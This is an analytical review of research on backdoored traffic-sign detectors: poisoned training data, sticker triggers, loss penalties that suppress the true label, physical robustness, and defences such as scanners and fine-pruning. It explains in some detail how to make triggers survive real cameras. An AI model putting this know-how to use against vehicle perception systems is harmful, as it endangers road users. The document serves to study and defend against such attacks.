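The most relevant recent test is *BadDet+* (Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues, 2026), which used the Mapillary Traffic Sign Dataset, a collection of street photographs, and four detectors: Faster R-CNN, FCOS, YOLOv5 and the transformer-based DINO. The trigger was a blue square with sides a tenth as long as the shorter side of the sign's bounding box, roughly the proportion of a 3-inch Post-it note to a 30-inch stop sign. The researchers discarded triggers smaller than 4 pixels, which excluded signs less than about 40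 pixels across, including most distant ones.

The table shows the two figures reported for each detector, in per cent and averaged over three fixed arrangements of the trigger. The attack success rate is the share of triggered signs for which the detector outputs the attacker's label, and the true detection rate is the share for which it still outputs the correct label. "Poisoning only" is the method from *BadDet*.

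| Detector | Poisoning only: false label appears | Poisoning only: true label remains | BadDet+: false label appears | BadDet+: true label remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS | 93.3 | 34.5 | 96.4 | 6.8 |
| Faster R-CNN | 95.7 | 85.7 | 97.8 | 4.1 |
| DINO | 94.1 | 5.8 | 95.7 | 2.0 |
| YOLOv5 | 96.6 | 3.1 | 92.0 | 7.5 |

Simple poisoning made every detector report the false label more than 93 per cent of the time, similar to the 90 to 94 per cent that Gu and colleagues reported for their stickers. But Faster R-CNN also reported the true label on 85.7 per cent of the triggered signs, and on 97.9 per cent when the triggers were placed randomly. Faster R-CNN and FCOS still produced some double labels even when Dunnett and colleagues raised the poisoning ratio to 100 per cent.

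The effect on a car would depend on how its software handles two labels for one sign. The attack may still work if the software keeps only the label with the higher confidence, but it fails if the software stops the car whenever either label is "stop sign".

This raises a question about the original experiment, which also used Faster R-CNN and ordinary poisoning. Gu and colleagues report how often the network labelled stickered stop signs "speed limit", but not how often it also labelled them "stop". Their untargeted network gave the correct label to only 1.3 per cent of stickered signs. Either the true labels had largely disappeared in that attack or the scoring allowed only one label per sign, and the published figures don't show which.

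To remove the true label, Dunnett and colleagues changed the training procedure as well as the data. For every predicted box that overlaps a triggered sign, they added a penalty to the detector's training error:

$$-\log\big[1 - \sigma(z - \tau)\big]$$

Here $z$ is the score the detector gives the sign's true label in that box, $\tau$ is a threshold, and $\sigma$ is a function that rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The penalty is close to zero when $z$ is far below the threshold and grows without limit as $z$ rises above it. During training, the penalty therefore lowers the true label's score on triggered signs, while the ordinary training error raises the false label's score. For Faster R-CNN, whose label probabilities sum to 1, they used the true label's score relative to those of the other labels.

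On Faster R-CNN, the penalty cut the share of true labels that remained from 85.7 to 4.1 per cent. It also reduced ordinary performance less than simple poisoning did. The clean detector's mAP was 55.3, compared with 54.0 with the penalty and 48.7 after simple poisoning. On YOLOv5, however, simple poisoning worked better by both measures. The attacker must also control the training, as in the outsourced training attack in *BadNets*, so someone who can only contribute images to a dataset could not use the method.

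Making signs disappear was much less reliable with poisoning alone. Dunnett and colleagues removed the boxes of triggered signs from the training labels so that the detector would learn to ignore those signs. This hid 94.4 per cent of triggered signs from DINO but only 4.2 per cent from Faster R-CNN. With the penalty, the success rate was above 92 per cent on all four detectors.

An attack success rate can also depend as much on the scoring as on the attack. Chan and colleagues reported a 62.8 per cent success rate for making Faster R-CNN misname objects in COCO photographs, whereas Dunnett and colleagues reported 99.5 per cent with the same poisoning method. Dunnett and colleagues used a different trigger, scaled it to each object, left out objects too small to carry it, and tested one triggered object at a time. Chan and colleagues had blamed their lower figure on COCO's many small objects,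 so leaving out the smallest ones probably explains a good part of the gap.

None of this repeats the switch from stop to speed limit. Dunnett and colleagues grouped the signs into broad classes, and Mapillary's labels put both stop signs and speed limits under "regulatory". If they used that grouping, the detectors had no separate stop and speed-limit labels to switch between. Their experiment does independently confirm that a small square pasted onto signs in street scenes can make several kinds of detector report a label the attacker chooses.

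### Has anyone repeated the Swedish experiment?

There is no known independent replication of the American-to-Swedish transfer experiment, though a student project or an unpublished rerun could easily have gone unnoticed. The notes to the released code cover only the American attacks, so anyone repeating the experiment would have to rebuild the Swedish part from the paper.

The closest substitute for a replication is a test by Chan and colleagues, who trained detectors on poisoned COCO photographs and then fine-tuned them on clean VOC photographs. They don't mention freezing any layers. Both datasets have a "person" class, so the attacker's target class was still available after fine-tuning, unlike "speed limit" in the Swedish network. The table gives attack success rates in per cent, measured on COCO before fine-tuning and on VOC afterwards.

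| What the trigger is meant to do | Faster R-CNN, before | Faster R-CNN, after | YOLOv3, before | YOLOv3, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invent a person | 95.4 | 93.8 | 95.8 | 92.1 |
| Hide a person | 80.0 | 63.0 | 57.4 | 50.9 |
| Turn one object into a "person" | 62.8 | 18.1 | 59.4 | 17.6 |
| Turn every object into a "person" | 47.4 | 13.9 | 48.5 | 14.5 |

The abstract of *BadDet* states that fine-tuning on another clean dataset "cannot remove the backdoor". That is fair for the attacks that make a detector report people who are not there or miss people who are, but the attacks that make it misname objects lost more than two thirds of their success. The real loss is probably larger, because VOC photographs are easier to attack. When Chan and colleagues poisoned VOC directly, Faster R-CNN misnamed 88.2 per cent of the objects, compared with 18.1 per cent after transfer.

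Chan and colleagues think the misnaming attacks fail because the two datasets define some classes differently, which changes the features that a trigger has to override. For example, the "tv" class includes computer monitors and laptops in VOC but only televisions in COCO. After fine-tuning, the trigger made the detector label 5 per cent of "tv" objects as people, compared with 38 per cent of cars. A trigger that makes the detector report a person where there is none doesn't have to override another object's features. The clean VOC photographs of people may also help this attack by preserving the link between person-like features and the label "person", much as clean stop signs did for the latent backdoor of Yao and colleagues.

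The stop-sign backdoor misnames a single object, and attacks of that kind no longer reliably produced the attacker's chosen label here. But the trigger still did a good deal of damage, as it did on Swedish signs. Chan and colleagues also scored the fine-tuned detectors on triggered images against the *true* labels. In the attack on every object, the trigger was a single patch in the top left corner of the image, where it covers few objects. It still lowered the mAP of Faster R-CNN from 75.6 to 47.7 and that of YOLOv3 from 81.2 to 44.6, although the detectors mislabelled only about 14 per cent of objects as "people". The two measures average differently, so they can't be subtracted, but the drop looks too large for those mislabelled objects alone to explain. Many other objects must have lost their correct label or had it reported with less confidence. This suggests that the detectors still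 responded to the trigger after the attacker had lost most of the control over the response.

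## Does a real sticker on a real sign set off the backdoor?

Almost all the success rates so far come from images with a digitally pasted trigger. *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World* (2020) points out that this assumes the attacker can alter the image between the camera and the network. An attacker with that much access to a car would have little need for a sticker. On a road, the attacker controls only the sign, and what reaches the network depends on the camera. The Post-it photograph from 2017 showed that a paper sticker can work, but not how often it does.

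### What a camera does to a sticker

A Post-it note is 7.6 cm wide and a typical stop sign about 75 cm, so the note spans about a tenth of the sign's width. When the sign is 30 pixels wide in the image, the note is about three pixels wide. The width in pixels of an object facing the camera is

$$w = \frac{fW}{Z},$$

where $W$ is its real width, $Z$ its distance and $f$ the camera's focal length measured in pixels. For an invented camera with $f = 1{,}000$, this gives:

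| Distance | Width of the sign (pixels) | Width of the note (pixels) | Area of the note (pixels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 m | 15 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 25 m | 30 | 3 | 9 |
| 10 m | 75 | 7.6 | 58 |
| 5 m | 150 | 15 | 231 |

With this camera, the note would fall below Dunnett and colleagues' 4-pixel minimum at any distance beyond 19 metres.

Turning the sign 60 degrees away from the camera also halves the apparent width of both the sign and the note. Motion blur degrades the image a little more. At 50 km/h, a car travels 14 cm during a 0.01-second exposure. If the sign is 25 metres ahead and 3 metres to the side, this movement blurs the image by about 0.7 pixels, which barely affects the sign but is more than a fifth of the note's width.

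A real sticker's colour is also less stable than that of a square pasted into an image. Shade, dusk and street lighting change how yellow the paper looks. In most cameras, each point on the sensor records only one colour, and software fills in the other two from neighbouring points. At the edges of a note three pixels wide, this mixes the yellow with the red of the sign. Compression can blur the colours further.

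A real sign and the sticker on it both look different as the angle, light and sharpness change. The training data contain real photographs of signs in many conditions, but the stickers pasted onto those photographs in 2017 did not vary in these ways.

### Triggers that differ from the ones in training

Li, Zhai and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Attack in the Physical World*, measured how sensitive a backdoor is to changes in its trigger. They trained classifiers on CIFAR-10 pictures, which are 32 pixels wide, using a 3-pixel-wide black and grey square in the bottom right corner as the trigger. Moving the square by two or three pixels cut the attack success rate from 100 to below 50 per cent. Darkening its grey parts also weakened the attack sharply, while lightening them had little effect.

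Li and colleagues then either mirrored the whole picture or shrank it slightly and filled the gap with a black border. The table gives attack success rates in per cent. For the last column, they applied random changes of the same kinds to the poisoned pictures during training.

| Change to the test picture | Fixed trigger, VGG-19 | Fixed trigger, ResNet-34 | Varied trigger, both networks |
|---|---|---|---|
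| None | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Shrunk by 2 pixels | 22.7 | 14.9 | 100 |
| Shrunk by 4 pixels | 1.6 | 1.5 | 100 |
| Mirrored | 1.1 | 0.8 | 100 |

The scores in the last column are perfect partly because the test used the same kinds of change as the training. As a physical check, Li and colleagues printed some of the triggered pictures and photographed them from near and far. The backdoor trained on varied triggers worked in all of these photographs, and the one trained on a fixed trigger failed. However, they don't say how many photographs they took, and a printed CIFAR-10 picture is very different from a road sign.

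The 2017 detector should be less fragile than the fixed-trigger classifiers, because its training stickers at least varied in size and position. *Detector Collapse* (2024) tests object detectors with the camera 1 to 5 metres from the trigger and at angles from 15 to 165 degrees, using 100 consecutive video frames for each range of positions. Triggers with a fixed pattern worked much less often as the angle and distance changed, but a real basketball remained effective after the researchers had trained the detector on varied images of the trigger. *Robust Backdoor Attacks on Object Detection in Real World* (2023) also reports that earlier detector backdoors work poorly under physical conditions, and proposes varying the trigger's size in training to imitate distance.

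### A yellow sticker on German signs

The closest known repeat of the Post-it test is in *The Image Scaling Attack* by Reif, Stolz and colleagues, a project of Radboud University and the German Aerospace Centre. In their system, the detector YOLOv8 finds the sign in a photograph, and a separate classifier with eight convolutional layers labels the cropped sign. Only the classifier had a backdoor.

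The researchers trained the classifier on GTSRB after adding a yellow rectangle or ellipse to 5 per cent of the images and relabelling them "100 km/h". They randomly varied the patch's shape, size, shade and position to imitate how a real sticker would look in different light and from different angles. They also hid the patches so that the full-size training images looked normal to a person.

These are the results on test images with pasted patches, in per cent:

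| | Honest classifier | Backdoored classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Clean signs labelled correctly | 97.14 | 97.08 |
| Signs with the patch labelled "100 km/h" | 3.31 | 99.03 |
| Signs with the patch labelled correctly | 89.65 | 4.31 |

About 3.6 per cent of the test images show a 100 km/h sign, which accounts for the 3.31 per cent that the honest classifier labelled as 100 km/h and most of the 4.31 per cent that the backdoored classifier did. The patch lowered the honest classifier's accuracy by 7.5 points, close to the 8-point drop that the yellow square caused in the honest American detector.

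Reif and colleagues then put a yellow sticker on real signs and photographed them. They report that the classifier labelled these signs "100 km/h" with high confidence, and that the sticker worked reliably in varying light and at different angles and distances. The classifier still labelled signs with a pink or green sticker correctly. However, they published no numbers for this physical test, including the number of photographs, the success rate and the false-alarm rate. The 99.03 per cent figure applies only to pasted patches.

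The test still improves on the 2017 photograph. It covered more than one set of conditions, and the pink and green stickers make it unlikely that the yellow one worked just by hiding part of the sign.

A second backdoor in the same project supports the case for varied triggers. Its trigger was a green rectangle that always had the same size, shade and position. Reif and colleagues found this backdoor harder to set off with a real object, because the green had to be close to the trained shade and in roughly the trained place. They also poisoned the data differently, which may account for some of the difference, but the result agrees with the CIFAR-10 results.

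Cropping probably helped the yellow sticker trigger the backdoor. The system rescales every crop to 64 by 64 pixels, with a margin around the sign, so a sticker a tenth as wide as the sign always spans about five pixels. Unlike a detector, the classifier therefore doesn't have to recognise the sticker at many different sizes, although enlarging a distant sign cannot restore lost detail.

The limitations the researchers state are mostly about concealment. Anyone who looks at the images after rescaling can easily see the patch, and the researchers tried their method only on the simplest way of rescaling an image.

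### Backdoors in the detector itself

A real trigger may be less effective against a detector than against a classifier. In *On the Credibility of Backdoor Attacks Against Object Detectors*, Doan, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested real objects as triggers in videos of signs and vehicles, filmed from moving cars and drones. They found that the usual method of pasting triggers into training images produces effective real-world attacks on classifiers but not on detectors. Dunnett and colleagues cite this finding as a weakness of the attacks in *BadDet*, using traffic signs as the example.

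The 2017 experiment tested pasted triggers on a detector, so the finding is a reason to doubt that its success rate of more than 90 per cent would hold on a street. The finding is consistent with the result of Reif and colleagues, who tested pasted patches on a classifier.

Doan and colleagues also developed their own poisoning method for detectors, MORPHING, which they call "remarkably successful" with physical triggers. Their website shows real stop signs that a detector labels "110 km/h" when the trigger is present. This is the nearest known physical equivalent of the 2017 switch from stop to speed limit. The same happens to give-way signs and 80 km/h signs, among others. A companion page, *MORPHING backdoor attack method and in the wild test dataset*, shows a different attack, in which the detector misses stop signs with the trigger. The test videos cover more than 40 scenarios with four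 kinds of trigger, according to *drive by fly by*, the page for the released dataset. The demonstrations show that the switch can happen on real signs, but its frequency can't be determined from selected videos.

Other researchers find little or no gap between pasted and physical triggers. *Backdoor Mitigation in Object Detection via Adversarial Fine-Tuning* (2026) compares pasted triggers on Mapillary signs with photographs of physical triggers on real objects. The attacks typically succeeded at least as often on the photographs. How often a defence restored the correct label varied more on the photographs, which the researchers attribute to light, viewing angle and print quality. *Natural Backdoor Datasets* (2022) describes earlier work in which real traffic cones set off a backdoor trained with digitally altered images.

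These results need not conflict. A pasted trigger that varies with the object in training may work well in photographs, while a cruder one fails. Still photographs may also be an easier test than video from a moving car. Both explanations are guesses, but under either one, a pasted trigger's success on the road depends on how closely the training images resemble real driving conditions.

### Measured success rates

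Several recent studies on real signs do report rates, though for triggers other than a plain sticker. *Stealthy Physical Backdoor Attacks against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, conference paper, 2025) used a pattern of chipped paint. *FIGhost* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) and *FRBAT* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, AAAI 2026) used fluorescent patterns visible only under ultraviolet light.

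| Study | Physical test | Attack success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | 1,000 photographs of 10 signs | 91.5 to 93.5 |
| Yuan and colleagues | 104 photographs from 5 m | 94.2 to 100 |
| Wu and colleagues, at night | 1 to 3 m, up to 25 degrees to either side | 90 to 100 |
| Wu and colleagues, at night | 4 m, same angles | 50 to 100 |

The chipped-paint study gives the best measure of how much less often the backdoor works on photographs than on digital images. With paint chips pasted into digital images, the success rates of its four classifiers were between 96.1 and 99.7 per cent. On the photographs, they were 3.4 to 7.5 percentage points lower. The thousand photographs show only ten signs, so they are not independent, and results on other signs could differ more than one would expect from a sample of a thousand. Jiang and colleagues don't report how a classifier without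 the backdoor labelled the same photographs.

Yuan and colleagues tested detectors, including Faster R-CNN, and vision-language models, which answer written questions about an image. In the attack that changes a sign's label, Faster R-CNN gave the attacker's label for all 104 photographs. The success rate fell considerably beyond 20 metres because the sign was too small in the image.

Wu and colleagues compare their pattern with the ordinary patch from *BadNets*, and report that it works better. These are attack success rates for pasted triggers, in per cent, averaged over four classifiers:

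| Signs | Plain patch | Fluorescent pattern |
|---|---|---|
| German | 90.7 | 97.1 |
| Belgian | 71.3 | 97.0 |
| Chinese | 87.8 | 97.6 |

They don't state the size of the plain patch, and its size could account for some of the difference. They offer no measurements for real stickers. They compare photographs of the triggers and argue that someone could notice a permanent sticker and remove it before the attack. This makes their own pattern harder to discover, but not more reliable. In daylight, the pattern was not clearly visible at 3 metres or more, whereas a yellow note needs no special lighting. The plain sticker may still be the more practical trigger for a car approaching a stop sign by day.

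Their test of trigger size is also relevant to the Post-it note, which covers about 1 per cent of the square around a 75 cm sign. When the pasted fluorescent pattern covered 1 per cent of the image, the attack success rate was 95.0 per cent on Chinese signs, 53.1 per cent on German ones and 5.6 per cent on Belgian ones. At 5 per cent, the success rate was at least 94.5 per cent on all three. The 2017 results suggest that an opaque yellow square is probably easier to learn than a partly transparent pattern, but a trigger the size of a note is still close to the size at which the attack becomes unreliable.

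### Stickers that nobody meant as triggers

Real signs collect stickers, graffiti and damage. Yuan and colleagues observe that many carry brightly coloured graffiti, and Reif and colleagues say colourful stickers on signs are common. If some of these marks trigger the backdoor, cars will mislabel signs even when no attacker is nearby.

Jiang and colleagues measured the risk for chipped paint, using digital images. When they trained a classifier only on the chosen pattern, random paint chips set off the backdoor almost as readily:

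| Signs | Training | Chosen pattern (%) | Random chips (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | Chosen pattern only | 97.8 | 80.5 |
| Chinese | With correctly labelled random chips | 96.3 | 0.01 |
| German | Chosen pattern only | 99.5 | 87.7 |
| German | With correctly labelled random chips | 99.7 | 0.05 |

The detector had evidently learned to respond to chipped paint in general rather than to one pattern of chips. Adding random chips with correct labels to the training data fixed this almost completely and barely affected the attack. But the attacker has to predict which lookalikes will appear on the road, and the test used the same kind of random chips as the training.

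Training on varied yellow stickers makes the backdoor respond to a real note in poor light or at an odd angle, but probably also to other people's yellow stickers, which would make it harder to keep secret. Reif and colleagues taught their classifier to respond to yellow patches of many shapes, sizes and shades. Their tests with pink and green stickers show that colour matters, but they report no test with ordinary yellow stickers. Yellow alone doesn't seem to trigger the backdoor, since the classifier still recognised the German priority-road sign, which is partly yellow. The published results for the 2017 detector don't cover lookalike stickers either.

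Testing could miss accidental activations even if they are frequent in use. If one stop sign in 2,000 carries a sticker that happens to trigger the backdoor, a validation set of 1,000 stop signs would more likely than not contain no such sign. But a fleet of cars that passes 100,000 stop signs a day would mislabel about 50 a day.

A developer might not recognise these errors as a backdoor, and could put a single mistake down to part of the sign being hidden. A targeted backdoor would be easier to notice, because yellow stickers would keep producing the same wrong label on different signs, while the errors from an untargeted one would look more like ordinary mistakes.

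### From a wrong label to a driving error

The models in these experiments output a label or, for the vision-language models in Yuan and colleagues' work, a sentence of driving advice. A car's behaviour also depends on what its software does with that output, and a production system may combine many video frames or check the sign against a map.

Combining frames works well against random errors, which tend to cancel out. A sticker is on the sign in every frame, so the errors it causes don't cancel out, but it may be too small to have an effect until the car is close. Suppose the invented camera from above records 30 frames a second on a car travelling at 50 km/h. The detector can recognise a stop sign from 50 metres, but the note doesn't set off the backdoor until the car is 25 metres away, where the note is three pixels wide. The detector then outputs "stop" in about 54 frames before the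 first "speed limit". At the same speed, the camera would record about 32 more frames before the car was 10 metres from the sign.

Software that takes a majority vote over those frames would stop the car, but software that relies on the latest or largest view of the sign might cancel the stop. At 25 metres, the car could still stop in time by braking at about 3.9 metres per second squared, which is firm but well short of an emergency stop.

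Yuan and colleagues argue that the weaker effect at long range does not reduce the threat, because a car decides only once it is close enough to recognise the sign. That holds if the sign and the sticker become recognisable at about the same distance. If the sign is large and the sticker is small, the car can recognise the sign before it can recognise the sticker.

A map could also help, because if it records a stop sign at the junction, the software can detect that a "speed limit" label there conflicts with it. The software still needs a rule for resolving the conflict. Road authorities move and replace signs, so a rule that always favours the map would ignore new stop signs. The risk also depends on the type of error. The fluorescent attack by Yuan and colleagues made the model label other signs "stop", so the risk there, as with the latent backdoor, is needless braking rather than a missed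 stop.

Evidence from commercial systems concerns adversarial attacks rather than backdoors. *The Translucent Patch* reports that Tesla's driver-assistance system misclassified a stop sign when researchers put a red translucent patch on the camera lens, not on the sign. This shows that a commercial system can misclassify a stop sign, but not that a backdoor triggered by a sticker would get past the system's other checks.

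*REAP* (2023) is a benchmark of more than 14,000 signs in real street images, with adversarial patches adjusted to each sign's angle and lighting. Patch attacks appeared to be a smaller threat than earlier work had suggested, and success in simpler digital tests did not predict success in these realistic ones, which is a reason for caution about laboratory figures. Backdoors trained on varied stickers may work better. No known test has put a sticker backdoor into a production car's sign recognition and measured whether the car drove differently.

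## Could a user notice or remove the backdoor before deployment?

A driver cannot inspect the network in a car, so the company that installs the sign detector has to do any checking. The company can verify the file it downloads, look at the training images if it has them, and search the network for a trigger. It can also try to remove a backdoor without knowing whether there is one.

### Verifying the download

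In the Caffe Model Zoo, 20 of the 27 models with description pages had no checksum. Gu and colleagues also found that the download script, which verified checksums properly, failed on 22 of the 27 models, so most users probably downloaded the files by hand and skipped the check. The weights were usually on an outside server. An attacker could replace them by breaking into that server or, where the connection was unencrypted, by altering the file during the download.

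Keras, the other library they examined, downloaded the weights automatically and had a checksum on record for every model, but a bug kept it from ever comparing the checksum with the file. When the researchers changed a recorded checksum to all zeros, Keras still loaded the model. They reported the bug to the maintainers. These findings describe the two libraries as of the paper's publication in 2019.

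An attacker who can edit both a model file and the web page that lists its checksum can make the two match. A digital signature is harder to fake because the author signs the file with a private key, and users verify the signature with a public one. Someone who breaks into the server can't produce a valid signature for a different file without the private key. Gu and colleagues recommend that model libraries use both checksums and signatures, as some software distribution systems already did.

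However, neither measure protects against a dishonest author. A checksum or signature shows only that the file is the one its author released, so it would still be valid if the author had trained the backdoor into the network. Scanning the file for malicious code would not help either, since the backdoor consists of ordinary weights, in the same number and arrangement as in a clean network. The user can still use a signature to identify who released the file, which helps in deciding whether to trust it.

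Experts still have to recommend verifying where a model came from. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) is the final report of TrojAI, a research programme on backdoors run by IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency. The report advises organisations to combine checks on a model's origin with careful data sourcing, input filtering and monitoring after deployment, because no single safeguard is enough. It also describes vetting all the public data and third-party models an organisation relies on as impractical for any one organisation.

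### Looking at the training images

A person could notice the stop-sign attack by looking through the training data, without any special tools, because the poisoned pictures show stop signs labeled "speed limit".

The objection is strong for the 2017 data. According to the workshop version of *BadNets*, every stop sign in the training images got a stickered copy. If the ratio of stop signs to speed-limit signs in the training images was close to the roughly 30 to 23 that the published averages imply for the test images, more than half of the pictures labelled "speed limit" showed stop signs. Someone who opened ten of those pictures at random would almost certainly have found a stop sign.

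Poisoned images are harder to find by sampling when they make up a smaller share of the data. If 1 per cent of the images are poisoned, an inspector has to look at about 300 random ones for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one. That would still take only an afternoon, and sorting the images by label would make it quicker. Reif and colleagues hid their yellow patches from this kind of inspection, but the images were still mislabelled.

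An attacker can also leave the labels correct. This is called a clean-label attack, while the original method is a dirty-label attack. In the simplest version for road signs, the attacker would put stickers on pictures of real speed-limit signs, so that the network learns to treat the sticker as evidence for "speed limit". An inspector would see only correctly labelled signs, some with stickers on them. But the attacker can poison only pictures of the target class, which limits how much of the data can be poisoned. When Abad and colleagues tested a clean-label attack on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes, an entire class made up only 1 per cent of the data.

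Many users never see the poisoned images, which is the better reply to the objection. Someone who downloads a finished detector gets a file of weights. The download page may name a public dataset, but the user can't tell whether the author trained on that dataset or on an altered copy. A company that pays someone else to train its detector has the clean images it sent to the trainer, but inspecting them won't show what the trainer added.

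The objection therefore applies when an attacker slips pictures into a dataset that the user then trains on, but it is weak in the two situations that *BadNets* describes, where the attacker does the training.

### Searching the network for a trigger

A user who has only the network can try to work backwards from its behaviour to the trigger. The best-known method is *Neural Cleanse*, which needs some clean images but no knowledge of the trigger and no poisoned data. The user

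1. chooses a label, such as "speed limit",
2. searches for a patch that makes the network give this label to clean images of other signs,
3. makes the patch as small as possible while it still works,
4. repeats the search for every other label, and
5. compares the patches and flags any label whose patch is unusually small.

The second and third steps are a single optimisation problem. For a label $t$ and clean images $x_1,\dots,x_n$, the search minimises

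$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L\big(F((1-m)\odot x_i + m\odot p),\; t\big) + \lambda \|m\|_1.$$

The mask $m$ determines which pixels the patch covers, $p$ holds the patch's colours, and $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. The first term is small when the network $F$ gives the patched images the label $t$. The second term grows with the area of the patch, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of that term.

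*TROJANZOO*, a 2020 comparison of attacks and defences by Pang, Zhang and colleagues, says the method assumes that an abnormally small change is enough to move images from the other classes to the target class in a backdoored network. A patch that made a clean detector read every stop sign and warning sign as a speed limit would probably have to cover much of the sign, whereas a patch the size of a Post-it note was enough for stop signs in the network that Gu and colleagues trained. A small, fixed sticker with one target label is close to the ideal case for this search.

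The comparison between labels is less reliable when there are few of them. A common outlier test divides each value's distance from the median by the median of those distances. Suppose the smallest patches for three labels cover 1, 30 and 32 per cent of the sign. The distances are 29, 0 and 2, so the 1 per cent patch scores 14.5 and clearly stands out. If the patches cover 1, 30 and 60 per cent instead, the distances are 29, 0 and 30, and the 1 per cent patch scores only 1. The American detector had just three labels, so one unusual value could make this kind of test miss its backdoor.

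The published results don't establish whether the sticker affects only stop signs. If it does, a search for one patch that works on every sign outside the target class could miss it. To find such a trigger, the user would have to try each pair of true label and target label separately. There are six pairs for the American detector, but 1,806 for the 43 classes of German signs.

### Backdoors that the search fits badly

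Comparing the labels is the wrong test for a random-target backdoor, because there is no single target label for the search to find. The yellow square left the two wrong labels about equally likely, so it would not reliably produce "speed limit" or any other label. A slightly altered square might be enough to produce whichever label the search was targeting, but then the patches for all three labels would be small and none would stand out.

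The user could instead look for a small patch that causes errors of any kind, but honest networks also make more mistakes when something covers part of the sign. The yellow square lowered the honest American detector's accuracy by 8 points. Reese and colleagues report that normally trained detectors with no backdoor can have patches that succeed more than half the time. A search for any damaging patch would therefore find something in almost every detector.

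The latent backdoor of Yao and colleagues targets a label that the network doesn't have yet, so to find it, the user would have to search again after adding that class. For an ordinary targeted backdoor, the best time to search is instead before retraining, while the attacker's label is still there. This kind of search would have had no obvious target to find in the Swedish network.

### How well do scanners work on detectors?

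Scanning a detector for a backdoor takes much longer than scanning a classifier, because the scanner must check many possible boxes as well as the labels. In one of TrojAI's detector rounds, entrants had ten minutes per model, but existing scanners, including *Neural Cleanse*, needed about 50 hours on average.

A team from Purdue University and the University of Massachusetts built a faster scanner, ODSCAN. It first picks the few pairs of true and target labels that look most suspicious. For each pair, it places a patch on or around an object and adjusts the patch for a few steps to push all nearby boxes towards the target label. It then continues only with the boxes that respond most strongly. The team also restricted the patch to polygons, reasoning that a person must be able to attach a physical trigger to an object. A whole scan takes a few hundred seconds.

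On 594 detectors, about half of them backdoored, the scanner ODSCAN was right 94 per cent of the time on average. Six older scanners adapted from image classification averaged 61 per cent, not far above the 51 per cent from calling every detector clean.

TrojAI is especially relevant to road signs because its test team made the images for the early classifier rounds by pasting signs onto street scenes, with coloured polygons as triggers. Some triggers worked only on one class of sign, or only in one position. The team trained 19,264 models across the programme, roughly half of them with backdoors, and ran the entrants' scanners on models the entrants had never seen. This makes the results more trustworthy than those of researchers who test a defence on backdoors they made themselves.

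Reese and colleagues report the results as the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a scanner gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The best methods that search for triggers scored between 0.91 and 0.93 in the first four rounds of image classifiers, and 0.96 and 0.93 in the two detector rounds.

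These are good scores, but how far a user can trust an alarm also depends on how common backdoors are. Suppose that one downloaded detector in a hundred has a backdoor, and that a scanner correctly classifies about 94 per cent of both backdoored and clean detectors. Among 10,000 detectors, it would correctly flag 94 of the 100 backdoored ones and wrongly flag 594 of the 9,900 clean ones, so about six alarms in seven would be false. A car maker might accept that, since it could respond to an alarm by inspecting the detector more closely or changing supplier, but it could not treat an alarm as proof of a backdoor.

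For the two detector rounds, the entrants also received 144 and 121 sample models, on which they could tune their scanners before the test. Reese and colleagues warn that scanners easily overfit to the models in one round and are very sensitive to details such as the learning rate used in training. A user with a single downloaded detector may have no similar models to compare it with, and they consider scanning with so little data still under-explored.

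False alarms were a problem throughout the programme. Some clean models had learned shortcuts from their training data, such as associating cows with grass, and these behave much like a backdoor. Reese and colleagues call them "natural Trojans". An attacker can exploit them too, so a scanner that finds one has found a real weakness, though not evidence of tampering.

### Removing neurons that clean images don't use

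A user who can't tell whether a detector has a backdoor can still try to remove one. Liu and colleagues designed their method, fine-pruning, around the neurons that respond to the sticker and stay mostly inactive on clean images. The user

1. runs clean images through the network and records the average activation of each neuron in the last shared convolutional layer,
2. removes neurons one at a time, starting with the least active,
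3. stops when accuracy on clean images has fallen by a chosen amount, and
4. fine-tunes the remaining network on clean images.

Removing neurons tends to go through three phases. The first neurons removed respond to neither clean nor triggered images, so nothing changes. The next ones respond to the trigger, and removing them disables the backdoor while clean accuracy hardly changes. After that, the removal starts to damage ordinary recognition. The user sees only clean accuracy and cannot tell when the second phase begins or ends, so the method continues until accuracy drops. In the three networks that Liu and colleagues tested, the backdoor failed only after they had removed 68 to 82 per cent of the neurons in the layer.

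Fine-tuning after pruning repairs the damage pruning caused. It also helps when the backdoor shares neurons with the clean task and pruning has missed it. Without pruning, fine-tuning often leaves silent trigger neurons unchanged, for the same reasons as in transfer learning.

For one of their three tests, they rebuilt the untargeted attack on American road signs, using a yellow Post-it note as the trigger. The success rate, their measure for untargeted attacks, is one minus the ratio of accuracy on triggered signs to accuracy on clean signs. The last column, calculated from that rate, gives the share of stickered signs that the detector still labelled correctly. All figures are percentages.

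| Defence | Clean signs labelled correctly | Attack success rate | Stickered signs labelled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.9 | 99.1 | 0.8 |
| Fine-tuning only | 85.7 | 92.1 | 6.8 |
| Pruning, then fine-tuning | 87.3 | 28.8 | 62.2 |

The backdoor's success rate before any defence is 99.1 per cent in the results table and 99.2 in the text. Pruning without fine-tuning lowered it from 98 to 35 per cent and reduced clean accuracy by about 4 per cent. Pruning therefore accounted for most of the drop in the backdoor's success rate, while fine-tuning raised clean accuracy to slightly above its original level.

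Fine-pruning is worth doing on these figures. It took the detector from misreading almost every stickered sign to reading most of them correctly, and it ran in minutes. But the detector still got 37.8 per cent of stickered signs wrong, about three times its error rate on clean ones. Some of those errors would occur in any detector. The network without a backdoor in *BadNets* lost 8 points of accuracy, which is a success rate of 8.9 per cent by the same formula. The two experiments used different networks, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that what was left of the backdoor caused about 20 points of the 28.8 per cent success rate that remained after fine-pruning.

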